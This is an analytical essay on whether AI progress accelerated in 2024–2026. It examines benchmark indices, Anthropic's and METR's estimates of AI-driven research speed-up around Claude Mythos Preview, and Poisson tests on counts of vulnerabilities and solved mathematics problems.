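With p at 38% and r at 0.5, the chance is 26%, rising to 38% if the false alarms always coincide. Nobody has measured r here, but it is probably high. All the measures use many of the same models, so one unusually strong release affects them all. The maths index includes MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which are all also in the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that ECI scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons.

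In *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three data points.

The measures could also share a fault. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, points out that benchmarks changed at about the same time as models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. In the ECI, these newer benchmarks have slopes (α) about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so the same gain in capability produces a larger gain in score.

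The ECI's formula can allow for steeper benchmarks, but not for a change in which skills they test. If reasoning models improved mainly at mathematics and code, and new benchmarks mainly tested those skills, the index would rise faster even if the average rate of improvement across all skills had stayed the same.

METR also combines tasks from different collections. The shortest tasks, which are single steps in software work, come from a different collection than most of the longer ones. Longer tasks can require many correct steps in a row, so success rates on them rise more sharply, as exact-match scores do. METR's fitted curve uses a single slope per model for all the collections. Lewis argues that steady progress could therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks, and he finds that their total scores do speed up around that point. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no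 acceleration.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become steeper while the index still measured capability correctly, and some older ones may look shallow only because most recent models score near the maximum on them. He did not recalculate the ECI with only older or only newer benchmarks, because he expected the smaller data sets to be too noisy to show even a real bend.

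Ho and colleagues tested a related suspicion, that developers improve mainly on the benchmarks they advertise. They divided recent benchmarks by whether leading developers had reported results on them. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large. By November 2025, the steeper slope after April 2024 had raised the trend about 0.53 units above where the old slope would have put it. A bias of 0.12 units would explain less than a quarter of that rise, even if the whole bias had arisen since 2024. This is some evidence against a purely artificial bend, but it doesn't test Lewis's explanation, because developers also report results on reasoning benchmarks.

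### Whether capability has a unit

Vaintrob and Lewis also raise a more basic objection. To say that progress accelerated, we must compare the size of improvements in different years, which requires a scale on which a unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree does on a thermometer. If a benchmark only ranks models, we can stretch any part of its scale without changing the ranking, and this can bend a straight trend.

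On the ECI, the S-shaped curve determines the size of the intervals. With α at 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit of improvement, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. If capability instead rose in proportion to the score, the second improvement would be less than a third of the first. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, and it fit the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. Lewis expects the choice between such curves to have little effect on the broad trend. He is more doubtful that benchmarks as different as chess puzzles and science questions all follow the same curve.

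Impressions of individual models are not enough to show whether the pace of progress changed. On the ECI scale, GPT-5 is about 1 unit above GPT-4, and GPT-4 is only 0.6 above GPT-3, yet many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that GPT-3's score is unreliable. Lewis thinks the gaps between scores result from the method's assumptions and need not match anyone's impression.

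Vaintrob considers time horizons more natural than benchmark scores because they have a familiar unit. But each added minute of human work may not represent the same gain in capability. The horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so if every minute counted equally, that step would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Counting doublings avoids this conclusion, but it is also a choice of scale.

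Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. One reader of Lewis's essay argued that the straight ECI trend is consistent with exponential growth in time horizons because both show the same progress in different units. Another pointed out that temperature has the same problem. Different thermometers disagree between their calibration points, and scientists settled on a scale because it helped them predict things they cared about. Lewis also uses this history to show how measurement can improve, but thinks AI has far fewer fixed points to calibrate against.

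The objection is also weaker for sudden changes than for gradual ones. If the speed of progress suddenly doubles, it doubles on every smoothly stretched version of the scale, because stretching multiplies the speeds just before and just after the change by the same factor. But stretching can remove a gradual acceleration. An index that goes from 100 to 110, 121 and 133 in successive years is speeding up, but its logarithm rises in a nearly straight line. Since Epoch AI's smooth curves did nearly as well as its separate lines, the data can't show which kind of change happened in 2024. Even a sudden change could come from the measurements if, as Lewis suspects, the scale changes abruptly where one set of tasks replaces another.

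Forecasters can partly do without a natural unit of capability. The forecast from September 2024 was too low on the scale Ho and colleagues chose, whether or not its units measure equal amounts of capability. Anyone using that scale to predict benchmark scores needed a steeper line from then on.

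## April to November 2026: the Claude Mythos Preview jump and what later models showed

Epoch AI's comparison of curves could draw on well over a year of models released after the 2024 bend, but the next claimed acceleration rested at first on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and reported in the system card that the company's progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast.

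Those figures come from the Anthropic ECI (AECI), Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic calculates it from about 300 models, mostly in Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few models and benchmarks link the internal and public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Like Ho and colleagues, Anthropic fits a bent line to record scores and divides the later slope by the earlier one, but it uses only its own models and chooses the breakpoints itself. Anthropic introduced the ratio mainly to help rule out the possibility that AI is speeding up its research. If scores rise no faster than before, that is probably not happening, but a steeper slope could have many causes.

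### Why the April estimates ranged so widely

Anthropic calculated the ratio with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

In the second case, Mythos Preview is the only record after the breakpoint, so it determines the later slope almost alone. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.8 points. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart, and turning a two-month gain into a yearly rate multiplies the error by six, to 17 points a year, which is more than the entire old slope. Over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, the same error would be about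 7.5 points a year. The slope also depends on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the slope since Opus 4.6 would have been roughly half as steep.

With only one model after the breakpoint, a level jump and a slope change also look identical. A model six points above the old line could be the first on a steeper line, or later models could improve at the old rate from that higher level.

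The score itself was unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. The index's S-shaped curve turns small errors near the top of a benchmark into large errors in estimated capability. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The bars for Mythos Preview were large and may still have been too narrow. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, results from such subsets vary only half as much as results from completely new sets of benchmarks would. (The AECI is not a simple average, so this is a rough guide.)

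Anthropic also checked whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out, by refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then. This is a sensible way to look for false alarms, but there were only eight earlier record-setting models to test. Even if the test had found no false alarms among them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 31%.

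### Five months ahead of the old trend

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and the Opus 4.7 system card gives the size of the level jump. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line. AI Impacts measured jumps in older technologies in years of progress. By that measure, the Mythos Preview jump is 5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months.

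Whether five months is remarkable depends on how closely earlier models followed the line. If eight models are evenly spaced in time, the next one has to be about 3.1 times their typical scatter above the line to be significant at the usual 5% level. The factor is larger than the usual 1.96 because eight points leave both the line and the scatter uncertain. With a scatter of 1 point, the threshold would be 3.1 points and Mythos Preview would pass easily, but with a scatter of 2 points, it would be 6.2 points and Mythos Preview would narrowly fail. Anthropic described its past trend as steady, which makes the smaller scatter more likely, but the extra uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score raises the threshold.

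The estimate of the old slope also changed. In the Mythos Preview card, it was 15.7 points a year, also for models up to Opus 4.6. At that rate, 5.8 points would be about four and a half months of progress.

### What Opus 4.7 could and could not test

Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the historical trend, within the trend's error. Some readers took this as a sign that progress had not sped up.

Opus 4.7's score does count against one version of the claim, that all of Anthropic's models had been improving at 28.8 points a year since Opus 4.5. At that rate, Opus 4.7 should have been about 5 points above the old line. But Anthropic calculated the slope ratio using only its best models, which excluded Opus 4.7 because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. A test that uses only record scores can't count a lower-scoring model as evidence against an acceleration. To check for one with such a test, we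 have to wait and see how long the next record takes.

Opus 4.7 also came too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. Even if the pace had doubled on 7 April, nine days of faster progress would have added only about 0.3 points. The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't settle the question either. In its system card, dated 28 May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

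### Competing explanations in the spring

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told it in interviews that the AI models available at the time had given them little help. Anthropic called these accounts its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were sensitive. It added that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models. The company did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

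A larger training run was another possible cause. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ operations to train the model. That would roughly match the industry's long-run trend but could still be a large step for Anthropic. A one-off increase in scale would produce a level jump, after which progress could return to its old rate.

The choice of benchmarks could also have exaggerated the jump, and Anthropic called that choice its greatest uncertainty. The company used the benchmarks it normally tracks, but a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Removing whole families of benchmarks left the slope ratio relatively stable, which is somewhat reassuring. Naam tried converting the score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result, but his conversion gave at least one other model a score that didn't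 match its public figure.

Independent tests helped only in part, because they did not all use the same version of the model. Barry, the statistician who works with METR, pointed out that METR's time horizon and the first results from the UK's AI Security Institute came from an early checkpoint that was notably less capable than the version launched on 7 April. Those results therefore understate the jump. However, on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the launched version was only slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

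The broadest outside check concerned hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found a major advance in writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The whole jump is therefore unlikely to have come from Anthropic's internal benchmarks, though the index doesn't show how large the jump was across other kinds of work.

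Some observers looked for signs of a new trend outside benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth could speed up even if neither company's growth did. If one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd thought the next three to six months would show whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total.

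### Estimates from August to November

By August, Anthropic was saying in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic was less definite, putting its central estimate just below two and calling a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Like the 1.95 for 2024, this is too close to two for the difference to mean much. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

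According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, two later system cards estimated speed-ups of at least 1.5 times (Claude Opus 5.5) and about 1.7 times (Claude Haiku 5.5).

The most detailed evidence came from METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, whose staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR said that Anthropic's models seemed to have improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

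METR also made a broader judgement using interviews and other internal data. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The team had not expected a large acceleration, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress also depends on how fast computing power grows. METR therefore thought a clear speed-up would require a remarkable increase in something else. thezvi replies that METR was wrong not to expect a large acceleration, because the companies had been describing one for months.

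### What the unreleased models added

METR's data included models that the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, in August or September, and Model 4, in September or October. The data also included an unreleased model from 2022. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included these models.

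METR's dates for these models included the day each became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Using such dates puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones and reduces the distortion caused when a company changes how long it waits before a release.

The newer models also made it possible to tell a one-time jump from a change in the rate of progress. If Mythos Preview had been only a one-time jump, Anthropic's best models should have gained about 7 points in the following six months, at the old rate of about 15 a year. At METR's later rate of about 29 a year, they would have gained twice that. thezvi considers a single step at Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace, a defensible reading of the public models alone, but not once the unreleased models are included. Brinsa likewise reports that these models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time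 jump.

This is much better evidence than the April estimate, because people had noticed the possible bend before most of these models existed. However, there are fewer independent tests than models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong critique, dprkay (2026) notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and are probably checkpoints of the same underlying systems. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

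### How METR's estimate depends on its choices

The break date of October 2025 was not chosen blind, because Anthropic had already published a chart in April 2026 with a bend at Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for how the date was chosen, although Christiano's work on economic growth shows how much that can matter. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it also leaves out the choice of which models to include.

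Other choices matter even more:

| Analysis | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 card, without the newest unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay's fit with a separate level jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| The same, with the slope changing ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| METR's fits with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |

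The last row is the most troubling. The index has to estimate task difficulty and model capability together, and the result depends on the assumed distribution of difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

The rows with a separate jump allow for both a jump and a change in slope, as Lopez Bernal and colleagues' formula does. Leaving out the jump can inflate the slope. Suppose the old trend rises by 15 points a year and the new one by 24, which is 1.6 times as fast. Halfway through the first year of the new trend, one model also raises the level permanently by 4 points. If an analyst fits a single line from the end of the old trend through evenly spaced models from that year, its slope will be 28.5 points a year. That is 1.9 times the old slope, although the lasting acceleration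 is only 1.6 times.

dprkay thinks a large jump plus a moderate acceleration is the natural reading, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. His own preferred account is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently. He also allows that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match people's expectations. His charts show how fragile the picture is. When he left out the Mythos models, the others improved by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Both rates can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. They may have been catching up temporarily by learning from Mythos models' outputs.

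The estimate also depends on the pace in the earlier period. METR lists several possible reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, a new pace of 29 would be 1.6 times as fast, not 1.9.

The AECI consists mostly of tasks with answers a computer can check, so METR warns that it may overstate improvement in other work. It may also understate improvement. In a summary reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and cases in which the AECI had grown more slowly than models' practical impact.

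### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It believed that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Rodriguez explains part of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it lasted.

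The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry-wide bend in 2024 came from an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models showed no bend until late 2025. That bend was similar in size, with roughly straight lines before and after, so it could be the same effect of large-scale training in reasoning, about a year later. On this view, two companies have each doubled their pace once, and the frontier has not sped up fourfold.

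This weakens the argument from persistence. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and nobody credited it to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough. But the comparison relies on few public scores, and METR saw internal evidence on causes that nostalgebraist did not see.

Staff surveys don't settle the question. In April, Anthropic's employees reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double in speed only if that gain were about ten times larger. Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress about 1.75 times. By October, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If overall speed rises as a fixed power of productivity, this implies that progress sped up about 1.6 times by Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 times by Greenblatt's.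 METR's figure lies between them, but both calculations start from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

Hiring remains a possible contributor. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

### What outsiders cannot check

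METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Its agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR worked from records and about 15 interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. It therefore checked how Anthropic's scores should be interpreted but did not independently measure the models' capabilities.

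Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

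Outsiders can check METR's finding that the slope changed despite the redactions, since nostalgebraist also found the late-2025 bend in the public ECI. But the redactions keep them from checking the claim that AI caused most of the change.

Even people who see the private evidence can disagree about which models it applies to. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judges it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic had denied this in August. On 10 November, it told investors that it had now met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November,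 said that this model had probably not met the threshold.

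## August to December 2026: looking for jumps in discoveries instead of test scores

METR's estimate for Anthropic depends on the method that turns test scores into a scale of capability. Counting real discoveries, such as software flaws or solved mathematical problems, avoids that step because each discovery is a natural unit. Such discoveries also matter to people who have never heard of the benchmarks.

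The null model is the earlier rate of discovery, continued. If discoveries arrive independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When we expect λ discoveries in some period, the chance of exactly k is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The typical deviation is √λ, so a field that averages 100 discoveries a year will usually have between 80 and 120, while one that averages 4 will sometimes have 1 or 7.

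Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for changes in such rates in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026). They tested a single possible breakpoint, January 2026, which avoids the statistical penalty for searching over many dates, but they chose it with hindsight. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

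### Software vulnerabilities

The sharpest rise was in vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use to break into a system. METR gives counts for cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products:

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
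| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Luck can't explain even the smaller counts. The 2026 figure for cURL, 36 of the 45 flaws, covers 175 of the 540 days since the start of 2025. At a constant rate, about 15 of the 45 should have fallen in that period, and the chance of 36 or more is about 7 in 100 billion. The rise also extends beyond a few closely watched projects. By early August, the US National Vulnerability Database, which covers software in general, had as many entries for 2026 as for all of 2025.

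But the number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look. In April, Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and other companies have similar programmes. Fear of AI-assisted attacks may also have led people to spend more on ordinary searches. AI was credited with 15 of the cURL flaws, but the other 21 alone amount to nearly five times the 2025 rate. Either some people used AI without saying so, or they searched harder by other means.

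Many trivial flaws could also inflate the counts. METR found that serious flaws increased too, though generally less than minor ones. In cURL, the proportion of more serious flaws rose, and the number rated above low severity went from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in under six months. AI was credited with few of those 14, since 12 of its 15 finds were of low severity.

Dates are another source of error. Microsoft publishes most fixes in monthly batches and dates each flaw by when it was disclosed, so some of the 2026 flaws were found before 2026. The count to 11 August ends on a monthly release day. If it includes that day's batch, it covers eight of the year's twelve batches, and the yearly rate is about 2.3 times that of 2025 instead of 2.5.

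Known attacks have grown much more slowly. The security company VulnCheck, quoted by METR, counted 45% more published vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. Many of the new vulnerabilities may not be very useful to attackers, or users may have installed the fixes in time. It is also too early to tell, because attackers often start using a vulnerability months or years after its disclosure.

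### Records for algorithms

METR found no comparable change in seven series that track the efficiency of algorithms. The cleanest series tracks Stockfish, a chess program. A third party plays every development version against the same older version 20,000 times on the same machine, so faster hardware can't affect the result. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. Only one change to Stockfish is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.

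In the nanoGPT contest, where people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR counted five contributions credited to AI, which made up a fairly small share of the total improvement. Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple, cheap AI system improved the record on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible explanation is that AI companies, which have commercial reasons for secrecy, are keeping such improvements out of the public record.

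One of the seven series jumped within two months of the note. It tracks the exponent ω in matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers that underlies most AI systems. For large tables with n rows and n columns, the number of steps grows roughly as n^ω. Mathematicians lowered the best proven upper bound on ω from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25 (Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

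At the average pace from 1969 to 2024, a step of that size would take about 15 years. The previous record was two years old, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of about 13 years. At the much slower average pace since 1990, the same formula gives nearly 1,000 years. The step was 50 times as large as all the progress after 2010, so it is remarkable on either baseline, but the number of years means little. The series may also have ended, because OpenAI proved in November that no faster method exists in the computational model it studied, according to Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות*.

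### Lists of open problems

In mathematics, the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (jamesbrandecon, 2026) found only weak evidence in June that researchers were posting papers faster on arXiv, the main preprint server, except in AI itself. In METR's figures, the number of combinatorics papers nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. But AI makes papers easier to write, so the number could rise this much without any more discoveries.

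A list of open problems made in advance is better, because nobody can add easy problems to it later, but the famous lists are short. Mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. METR counts three more in roughly the eight months after Green's revision of December 2025, including one half-solved problem. At the old rate, we would expect 1.2 solutions in that time. The chance of three or more would be about 13%, so METR was right to call its evidence from such lists weak.

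The list of Paul Erdős's problems is much longer, but its dates are unreliable. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the website tracking them changed 111 problems from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. Recording old solutions late inflates the baseline rate and can hide a later acceleration. METR instead dated solutions by the publication years of the cited papers, and found an unexplained rise in solutions in 2024 and another rise in 2026, when many came from AI.

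A raw count of solved problems has no null model without a fixed list of problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website that reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Many of the solutions were for minor questions about number sequences, and some agents had correctly proved a wrongly stated version of the problem. Nobody knows how many of these questions people would have answered in an ordinary year, or whether anyone had tried.

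### Thirty-two problems in six months

Much stronger evidence came in the autumn. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published on 2 December, gives the most useful count of the whole wave of solutions. Of the 100 most-discussed open problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

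We can test this against a deliberately generous null model. Suppose mathematicians solved problems on the list at the record rate every year. We would then expect two in six months, and the chance of 32 or more is:

P(32 or more) = e^(−2) × (2³²/32! + 2³³/33! + …) ≈ 2 in 10²⁷

The choice of period makes no practical difference. An analyst who tried a six-month window starting in every month since 1992 would have about 400 chances to find something striking, and multiplying the probability by 400 still gives less than 1 in 10²⁴.

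A more serious concern is how djbinder made the list. It ranks problems by how often papers mention them, which makes it hard to favour the ones AI has solved. But the ranking is independent of the results only if it uses papers from before the wave. A proof of a famous problem prompts many papers about it, so counting recent mentions would push newly solved problems up the list. Mathematicians often eventually stop discussing a solved problem, so the list could also miss some solved in the 1990s and make the earlier rate look too low.

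These biases would have to be very large to explain the result. The chance of seeing 32 or more solutions in six months would reach one in twenty only if the expected number were about 23. That is 46 or 47 a year, nearly twelve times the recorded rate.

A different list also shows a large effect. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models produced that ranking by comparing problems in pairs and judging which is more important. The list keeps solved problems at their original ranks, which is good practice, but this edition has the same date as OpenAI's release, so it was hardly fixed well in advance.

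The definition of "solved" matters too. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of its 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems avoids most such disputes by using problems for which a computer program can check a proposed solution.

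### What the count leaves open

The calculation rules out luck at a constant rate, but not every ordinary explanation. The Poisson distribution assumes that solutions are independent, and these were not. The same unreleased model produced all the results in OpenAI's October release, and one new method can settle several related problems. If solutions always came in groups of four, the 32 would amount to eight independent events when we expected 0.5, and the chance of seeing at least that many would rise to about 1 in 16 million. With groups of 16, it would be 0.7%. If the whole wave was a single event, we can't estimate a new rate from it.

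Clustering also makes it hard to tell a level jump from a slope change. A powerful new model may quickly solve every problem within its reach, after which the pace depends on how soon a better model arrives. Counting solutions over the next six months would help distinguish a cleared backlog from a lasting increase in pace, although the remaining problems on a fixed list will tend to be harder.

Effort is harder to measure. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it solved 372, or 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company did not reveal which problems the model failed to solve. No group of mathematicians has ever attempted 4,000 major problems in a few weeks, so part of the rise comes from the number of attempts. Yet the attempts were possible only because each solution took the equivalent of about three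 hours of computing with OpenAI's public models. The extra effort confounds estimates of how much better the models became at a single attempt, but it is part of the answer to whether mathematics sped up.

The famous problems AI solved might also have been ones that happened to suit it. Finding a counterexample, for instance, can just require searching through enough cases. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

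The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is a further check because people had named it as a test of advanced AI before anyone knew which problems AI would solve. It is only one problem, so it can't establish a rate. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run the proof through several proof-checking programs and confirmed every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a solution in 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

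There is little doubt that AI caused the wave, since it produced these proofs or helped people find them. But the underlying capability may not have jumped. A proof is all-or-nothing, like the exact-match score in arithmetic. If many famous problems are about equally hard for AI, steadily improving models would solve almost none of them for years and then a large number within months. The count is therefore strong evidence of a sudden rise in discoveries, but much weaker evidence of a sudden change in the models.

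Smaller accelerations need more careful statistics. If the rate of solutions had risen 1.9-fold, the factor METR estimated for Anthropic's AECI scores, the same calculation with a baseline of four a year would give 3.8 expected solutions in six months instead of 2. Keeping the false-positive rate below 5% requires a threshold of at least six solutions, and the chance of reaching it would be only 18%. Detecting the change with 80% power would take about two and a half years. Over that time, a modest error in the baseline, a few clustered solutions or a convenient choice of starting date could produce a false 1.9-fold rise or hide a real one, but none of these comes close to explaining 32 solutions when 2 were expected.

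## What would count as evidence of a jump

When 32 solutions arrive in a period that should have brought two, the choice of test hardly matters. Most claimed jumps are far smaller, and for those the verdict can depend on luck or on decisions that the analyst makes along the way. Some of the safeguards against this come from published work, and others follow from the statistics:

| Requirement | What it guards against | Basis |
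|---|---|---|
| Choose the null model and the alarm threshold before seeing the results | Picking whichever version shows a jump | Advice of Lopez Bernal and colleagues; the idea behind Registered Reports |
| Measure the false-positive rate by simulation | Chance breaks found by searching | Done by Christiano and by Ho and colleagues |
| Repeat training runs and tests | A single lucky run | Done by Zhao and colleagues |
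| Use several metrics | A scoring rule that hides gradual progress | Argument of Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Test again on new questions | Memorised answers and lucky scores | Follows from the statistics |
| Give every model equal practice, tools and budgets | Better preparation that looks like higher capability | Practice: Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues; the rest follows from the statistics |
| Report every version and every test tried | The best of many results | Follows from the statistics |
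| Have an independent group repeat the test | Mistakes and favourable choices in one group's setup | Follows from the statistics |
| Check whether later models stay above the old trend | One unusual model | Follows from the statistics |

Not every claim needs all nine. Repeated training runs matter most for claims of **sharp appearance with scale**, because one run per size can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. Ten runs per size help only a little, because the share of runs that learn a skill then has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, and a true rise from 40% to 60% between two sizes could easily go unnoticed. With 200 runs, the standard error is at most 3.5 points. A developer with only one run per size can still report that the large model has an ability the small one lacks, but not that size caused the difference.

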